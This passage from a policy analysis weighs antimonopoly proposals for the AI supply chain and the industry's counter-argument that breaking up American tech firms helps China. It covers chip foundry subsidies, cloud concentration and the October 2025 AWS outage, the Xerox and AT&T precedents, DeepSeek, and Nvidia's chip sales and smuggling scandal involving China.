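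### What Washington has done since

The Commerce Department did not favour the weaker foundries as clearly as AELP had advised. In late 2024 it finalised grants of up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC and $4.7 billion for Samsung. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent. The following month the government converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. That brings Intel closer to being a national champion, a large domestic company that a government favours to help it compete with foreign rivals.

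These measures have helped pay for factories, and Samsung's 2nm project in Taylor, Texas, was advancing in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026). But none of them requires Apple or Nvidia to use a second foundry. TSMC's growing share is consistent with AELP's warning that subsidies to manufacturers would not change the market as long as customers could buy as before. It is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that TSMC had the best technology when demand for AI chips began to grow rapidly.

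### OMI's figures on cloud computing and Nvidia

The Open Markets Institute (OMI) has concentrated on the layers above the chip foundries. In its March 2025 submission, it wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft held two-thirds of the global cloud market and that Nvidia held 90 per cent of the GPU market.

The cloud figure is sound but needs a qualification about China, because OMI's source is a Synergy Research article entitled "Cloud is a Global Market - Apart from China". More recently, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* also put the three companies' combined share at roughly two-thirds. If the three companies split that share equally, they would contribute about 1,480 points to the HHI, and an unequal split would contribute more. The cloud market is therefore concentrated, but probably much less so than contract chipmaking.

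The Nvidia figure is weaker. OMI describes GPUs as the chips that prepare data centres for AI, and cites a Yahoo Finance article on the third quarter of 2024. The article's number almost certainly comes from Jon Peddie Research, which put Nvidia's share of add-in graphics cards for desktop computers at 90 per cent in that quarter. People buy most of those cards to play games. Analysts' estimates of Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs have usually fallen between 80 and 95 per cent, so OMI's figure may be roughly right even if it comes from a different market.

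Design & Reuse's *AI-Driven Foundry Boom* describes how Google, Amazon and Meta now design their own chips and order them from foundries. Nvidia's share of all AI chips must therefore be lower than its share of GPUs. AELP called the technology giants' move into chip design dangerous in 2024, arguing that they were seeking only to extend their power. These companies are also among Nvidia's most serious competitors.

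### Cloud computing as a public utility

OMI's main proposal is to regulate cloud computing as a public utility, as governments do with electricity and once did with railways. According to OMI's own summary, its November 2023 report called the cloud essential infrastructure and asked governments to separate ownership of it from the largest platforms. The 2025 submission adds that providers should offer fair, transparent and equal access and prices. The Nation (2025) reports that a later OMI study of the cloud also calls for rate regulation and for the three companies to divest their interests.

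Structural separation would stop one company from owning two lines of business whose interests conflict. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) explains that the owners of the big clouds supply the companies that rent computing from them, but also buy from them, compete with them and invest in them. A regulator could instead forbid Google to favour its own models over a customer's, but it would then have to detect every breach. If Google sold its cloud business, most of its motive to favour its own models would disappear.

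AELP praises chip companies that both design and manufacture chips, but this combination can create the kind of conflict of interest that OMI wants to remove from cloud computing. Intel, for example, wants to make chips for AMD and Nvidia while selling processors that compete with theirs. AELP would require foundries to treat all customers alike, a milder remedy than a breakup.

OMI argues that hospitals, banks and government services depend on so few providers that whole societies become vulnerable to foreign attack. Its utility proposal mostly deals with a different danger, that a provider might cut off a customer or charge unfair prices. OMI's examples include Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks in 2010, under pressure from a senator who cited national security. A duty to serve everyone would limit a private company's power to cut customers off, but it would not by itself keep a data centre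 running, and it would sometimes conflict with what officials regard as security.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A failure at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 shows the difference. Two automated processes that managed the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia interfered with each other and left the address blank. Many other Amazon services relied on that database, so they failed too, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The fault disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the British tax authority's website.

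OMI is right that a single fault can spread to organisations that share only a supplier. The concern extends beyond the antimonopoly school. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions in data centres can put vital national functions at risk. But the outage began in one Amazon region, and most of the company's other regions kept working, as did Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Customers with a working copy of their systems elsewhere had a much better chance of staying online.

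Selling Amazon's cloud business to a new owner would not have prevented the failure, because the new owner would have had the same software and data centres. Reliability standards might have helped, as might a rule requiring banks and public agencies to keep a usable backup with a second provider. Such a rule would apply AELP's dual-sourcing to the cloud. OMI has moved in this direction, and the cloud part of its Applied AI Project now aims to turn the debate about data centres towards the industry's "stability and resilience".

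### Public computing, open models and mergers

OMI also wants the government to build its own computing capacity, both in large centres such as the Energy Department's supercomputers and in networks of smaller ones. Start-ups and universities could then train models without renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and essential research could continue if a private provider failed or refused service. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a national AI research facility would cost $2.6 billion over six years, while OMI cites plans by the leading companies to invest about $1 trillion over five years. Public capacity on the smaller scale could support research and a few emergency services, but it would be too small to hold down cloud prices.

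Open-source models are a cheaper form of insurance. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot later withdraw it. OMI also asks for open training data so that outsiders can check what went into the model. Its submission does not address the obvious drawback that a hostile government can copy an open model as easily as anyone else.

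OMI wants to reform procurement to limit the large companies' hold on federal contracts, above all where national security or safety is at stake, so that agencies do not depend on one supplier. It does not propose a maximum share or a test for when a second supplier would be worth the extra cost. The Pentagon's old dual-sourcing rule, which AELP describes, would be an obvious model.

Finally, OMI asks the antitrust agencies to block acquisitions of AI start-ups and to treat some partnerships as mergers in disguise, because each such deal can leave fewer independent companies and create a single point of failure. To improve security, merger control would need to be combined with more choice in computing, because five independent developers that rent from the same cloud would all stop when it failed.

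OMI's 2025 submission still counted Apple among the dominant companies and did not yet include OpenAI or Anthropic. OMI later added both, which complicates its 2023 proposal to reverse the big platforms' investments and partnerships in AI. When OMI made the proposal, it would have protected young companies from dominant ones, but it would now also give more independence to two companies that OMI counts as dominant.

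## How do they answer the claim that antitrust action against large technology firms helps China?

Many remedies that OMI and AELP propose would shrink or restrain American companies that compete with Chinese ones. Trade associations and several think tanks argue that this would help China. AELP gave its fullest answer in Lucas Kunce's August 2020 article on TikTok, and OMI returned to part of the question in its March 2025 submission to the White House.

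### The industry's case

The industry's argument begins with the cost of research. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, argues in *To Lead the World in AI Development* that companies must spend billions of dollars on AI with no guarantee of a return, and that lawsuits would divert some of this money. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the largest technology companies committed $320 billion to AI in 2025. The federal government could not easily replace this money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *Beyond Economics* that American businesses spent $591 billion on research and development in 2021, four times as much as the government did.

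CSIS also argues that the armed forces depend on these companies. Amazon runs a special cloud for agencies with sensitive data, and AMD and Intel lead the world in a type of reprogrammable chip used in sensing and electronic warfare. China subsidises its own champions. CSIS puts state support for Huawei at $75 billion in 2022, but that figure almost certainly comes from a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* estimate, which covered many years of loans, grants and tax breaks.

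The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with large technology companies among its donors, calls Beijing's policy "pro-trust". According to ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?*, Chinese officials encourage or require companies to merge so that they can win markets abroad. China fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 for anticompetitive behaviour, as CSIS notes, but ITIF argues that the company's real offence was that its founder, Jack Ma, had defied the Communist Party.

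The industry's defenders also say that AI is already competitive. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* points to OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google and Meta on models, and to CoreWeave, a new cloud company. ITIF also argues that investments by Microsoft, Google and Amazon give start-ups the money and computing power they need.

These claims are in tension. The country has less need to keep the largest firms intact if start-ups can lead the field, but if start-ups can lead only because those firms fund them, the market is less open than ITIF suggests. The industry's strongest argument is that profits from search, shopping and advertising pay for long-term research that outside investors would not fund. None of these groups asks for complete immunity from antitrust law. R Street wants officials to pursue particular violations instead of targeting companies for their size, and CSIS concedes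 that start-ups may innovate less when they expect a larger company to buy them.

### Are monopolies reliable partners?

Kunce's article appeared in ProMarket the day after President Trump signed an order to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook had cited competition with China as a reason not to break up American technology companies. Kunce replied that Schmidt and Sandberg were assuming monopolies are reliable partners for the government and more effective than open markets, and he rejected both assumptions.

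Kunce argues that companies are less reliable than the Marine Corps. Military officers swear an oath to defend the Constitution and elected officials answer to voters, but company directors answer to shareholders. A company might promise to stay out of China in return for protection from antitrust law, then break the promise when keeping it became expensive. Kunce calls such promises unenforceable, which is too strong, because Congress can write them into law, as it has done with export controls. His argument also applies to small companies, whose owners want profits too, but monopoly makes the problem worse because the government has no other supplier. He expected Washington to rescue Boeing if necessary, for example, because the armed forces had nowhere else to buy much of their aircraft.

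Kunce's main example is Facebook's treatment of two video apps. Facebook cut off Vine, an American short-video app, from its network, and leaked emails show that Mark Zuckerberg approved the decision himself. In the spring and summer of 2018, when Facebook was trying to open an office in Hangzhou, it let TikTok advertise heavily. Kunce puts TikTok's spending at more than $1 billion and its share of all ads in Facebook's iPhone app at 15 to 22 per cent.

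The emails are genuine, but they do not show that Facebook killed Vine. The app still had 40 million users seven months after Facebook cut it off in January 2013, and Twitter, which owned it, did not close it until four years after the cutoff. The advertising figures are inconsistent too. Kunce also says that TikTok was spending $3 million a day, and at that rate spending $1 billion would have taken 11 months. That sum was less than 2 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, so the 15 to 22 per cent probably describes a narrower sample of ads.

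A rule that made Facebook treat all apps alike would have protected Vine, but it would also have required Facebook to sell advertising to TikTok. The rule might have given TikTok a stronger American competitor, but it would not have kept TikTok out of the United States. Kunce was also too quick to dismiss Facebook's imitations of TikTok as failures. Instagram had launched Reels two days before his article appeared, and Reels became one of the company's most popular products. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, could keep Instagram, largely because TikTok had become a strong competitor.

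Google's departure from Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, is a better test. Google decided to leave in 2018 after its employees protested, and Kunce wrote that defence officials were powerless to stop it. The company has since returned to military work, winning a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in 2022. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and that July it received an AI contract worth up to $200 million. Commercial incentives can therefore bring a large company back, though the Pentagon controlled neither Google's departure nor its return. Maven continued because Palantir and other contractors took over the work, which is good evidence for having several suppliers.

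Kunce's less famous example, Boston Dynamics, is more relevant to antitrust law. Google bought the robotics company and withdrew it from a research alliance with the Defense Department. An unnamed Army researcher, the only source for the estimate, told Kunce that this set the alliance back by years. Officials could have prevented the withdrawal by blocking the purchase or attaching conditions to it.

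### Are they more effective than open markets?

Kunce's evidence on effectiveness comes from the 1980s, when, he writes, Japan protected its national champions while the United States broke up AT&T and pursued IBM. This made room for Microsoft, Sun, Lotus, Apple, CompuServe and America Online to grow, and Japan fell behind.

On 8 January 1982, the Justice Department settled with AT&T and dropped the suit it had filed against IBM in 1969. IBM had called 856 witnesses, and the government obtained no remedy, according to the law professor Tim Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*. Wu nevertheless argues that fear of the court restrained IBM. In 1969 the company began to sell software separately from its computers, which helped independent software companies grow, though it also had commercial reasons for doing so.

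The dates weaken Kunce's account of the AT&T breakup, because five of his six companies already existed when it took effect in 1984. The breakup could have helped them expand, but not start. Japan was also less devoted to single champions than he implies. NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba all made computers and memory chips and competed fiercely. Kunce's chronology is also hard to reconcile with Barry Lynn's, which dates the decline of American antitrust policy to 1981. If Lynn is right, the United States overtook Japan while American enforcement was weakening.

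Alcoa is a stronger example. It was the only American producer of new aluminium before the Second World War, and it could not meet the military's needs. Kunce writes that the government broke the monopoly by supporting competitors such as Reynolds, and that the resulting boom helped to win the war. Reynolds started production in 1941 with a government loan, and American output rose more than fivefold between 1939 and 1943. But most of the increase came from plants that the government paid for and Alcoa ran. Real competition began after the war, when officials sold many of those plants to Reynolds and Kaiser. Alcoa's history supports public investment in new capacity, followed by a deliberate choice of who should own it. AELP's plan for chip subsidies follows much the same logic.

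### The Xerox counterexample

Rob Atkinson, the president of ITIF, responds with the example of Xerox. In 1972 the FTC accused the company of monopolising the copier market, and in 1975 Xerox settled by agreeing to license its patents to anyone for royalties of no more than 1.5 per cent of the licensee's revenue. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) reports that Xerox's share of the American market fell from about 95 per cent to less than 14 per cent within four years, and that Japanese companies took most of the share it lost.

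Robin Mamrak's research confirms an important part of this account. Mamrak compared technologies covered by Xerox's patents with other technologies and found that, after the settlement, Xerox's competitors filed about 160 more American patent applications a year in the affected fields. Established Japanese companies were responsible for most of the increase, and the settlement had no measurable effect on American companies. Xerox reduced its patenting only modestly.

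Mamrak's explanation is less damaging to antitrust law than ITIF's. Canon, Ricoh and other Japanese companies built small, cheap copiers for customers Xerox had neglected, and Americans got better machines at lower prices. ITIF does not say whether its 14 per cent refers to machines or revenue, which matters because Xerox sold mostly to customers who needed large machines.

Lynn considers the same policy a triumph. In *Who wins after U.S. antitrust regulators attack China* (Fortune, 2018), Atkinson and Michael Lind quote an article in which Lynn and Phil Longman list Xerox among the companies that officials forced to share their technology between 1945 and 1981. Lynn called this "the greatest dissemination of industrial knowledge in human history". The two sides largely agree that knowledge spread, but they disagree about whether it matters which country used it. ITIF replies that Japan was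 an ally, whereas China is not.

Atkinson also cites RCA, whose patents the Justice Department opened to American competitors in the 1950s. He writes for American Compass that the company then turned to Japanese licensees for income, which resembles the Xerox case. His AT&T example, in the *Wall Street Journal*, is different because AT&T sold its equipment subsidiary's foreign factories in 1925 to ITT, another American company.

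The Xerox settlement is a stronger warning against some AI remedies than others. If a court made Google sell its cloud business to American investors, Chinese companies would receive no technology, and export controls would still apply. OMI's proposal for public investment in open-source AI is closer to the Xerox settlement, because Chinese developers could also use the open-source models.

### OMI on innovation and American dominance

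In its March 2025 submission, the Open Markets Institute disputes that large companies are the best innovators. It writes that "empirical research shows" that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple are less innovative than start-ups and small businesses, because bureaucracy discourages them from taking risks, but it gives no source for the research. It adds that the five companies suppress innovation elsewhere by buying young firms or hiring away their staff.

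The history of AI is more mixed. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the method behind almost all current language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was quicker to turn it into products. CSIS notes that large companies lead in patents and research spending, although both are poor measures of useful invention. OMI could more easily defend the narrower claim that dominant companies hesitate to launch products that threaten their existing business.

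OMI objects to the goal of American dominance, yet it opens its submission by promising an AI industry that "leads the world and secures US national security" and closes by promising American leadership again. These positions are consistent if leadership means having the best technology and dominance means controlling other countries' access to it, but OMI defines neither word. If a European hospital moved its records from Amazon's cloud to a European one, OMI could count this as a gain in resilience, while CSIS would probably count it as a loss for the United States. OMI is therefore answering a somewhat different question from the one the industry asks, and its submission does not discuss competition with China.

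### DeepSeek and the models of late 2026

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at what seemed a fraction of the cost. Both sides of the antitrust debate cited it as evidence. A commentary published by Brookings (2025) argued that disruptive start-ups drive innovation in AI, and that Washington should use antitrust law to encourage them. Jamison (2025), in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, argued that if a newcomer could catch up so quickly, the barriers supposedly protecting American monopolies were temporary and officials had no need to remove them.

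Lina Khan argued in the press that DeepSeek showed the harm done by weak competition, but she was not speaking for OMI or AELP. OMI's submission, sent eight weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1, does not mention the model.

Neither lesson follows easily from R1. The widely quoted training cost of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1, and excluded salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases. DeepSeek also used Nvidia's chips, and Jamison acknowledges that it reportedly took advantage of existing American models. DeepSeek showed that a small company could follow the leaders cheaply, which is easier than overtaking them.

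In late 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers have the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, an earlier AI Frontiers article, reports that Alibaba's Qwen had already overtaken Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open models, and that many Western companies were running Chinese models on American chips.

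Both sides can cite the American lead. Two of the three leading companies began as start-ups, as the antimonopoly school would hope, but both grew with money and computing power from the giants. China's developers include Alibaba, itself a giant, and newcomers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The ranking cannot show what a breakup would do, because the United States took its lead while its largest technology companies were intact.

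American companies disagree on how to respond to China. When Washington considered a ban on Chinese models in July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The companies' positions matched their business interests, much as Kunce would have predicted.

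### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia is the most recent test of Kunce's doubts about reliability. DW reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long lobbied the White House to relax limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. According to Forkast, the rules that followed set a 25 per cent fee and capped exports at half the volume of American sales. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts feared Nvidia would use scarce factory capacity for China at the expense of American customers.

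Legal sales turned out to be small. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported an official's testimony to Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that about 40,000 had arrived. Beijing's attitude may partly explain the low sales. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had approved in July 2025, and Nvidia stopped making it.

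The smuggling allegations involve far larger numbers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald writes that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Renting the chips to Chinese companies from data centres outside China is generally legal. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that no charges in the Megaspeed case were public by 1 December.

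In November 2026, Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang, who had admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026) reported that he resigned on 12 November. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) described a letter sent five days later, in which 15 security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to smuggling.

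AppleInsider's *Jensen Huang is reinstated as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that the board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November, after saying that it would not bring him back. Nvidia said that senior government officials had given their views and that the board was confident his return posed no risk to national security. The investigation continues, and the company has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he had never given the executive confidential information and did not believe that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

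The OMI and AELP papers that discuss China and chips all predate the scandal. Fight for the Future, a separate campaign group, made the antimonopoly case at the time. Its *China isn't the boogie man in the Nvidia Saga* (2026) blamed the scandal on the failure to regulate monopolies and said that Huang should not be able to hold the world economy hostage.

Kunce's argument helps explain part of what happened. Nvidia profits from sales that Washington wants to restrict, and a government that depends on one supplier has a strong reason to keep that supplier stable. But the legal sales had the president's approval, and nobody has proved that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers. More competition might not have stopped the smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which has several large competitors, with smuggling AI servers to China. If three companies shared Nvidia's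 market, each would still want Chinese customers. Officials would have more sellers to watch, but would find it easier to punish any one of them.
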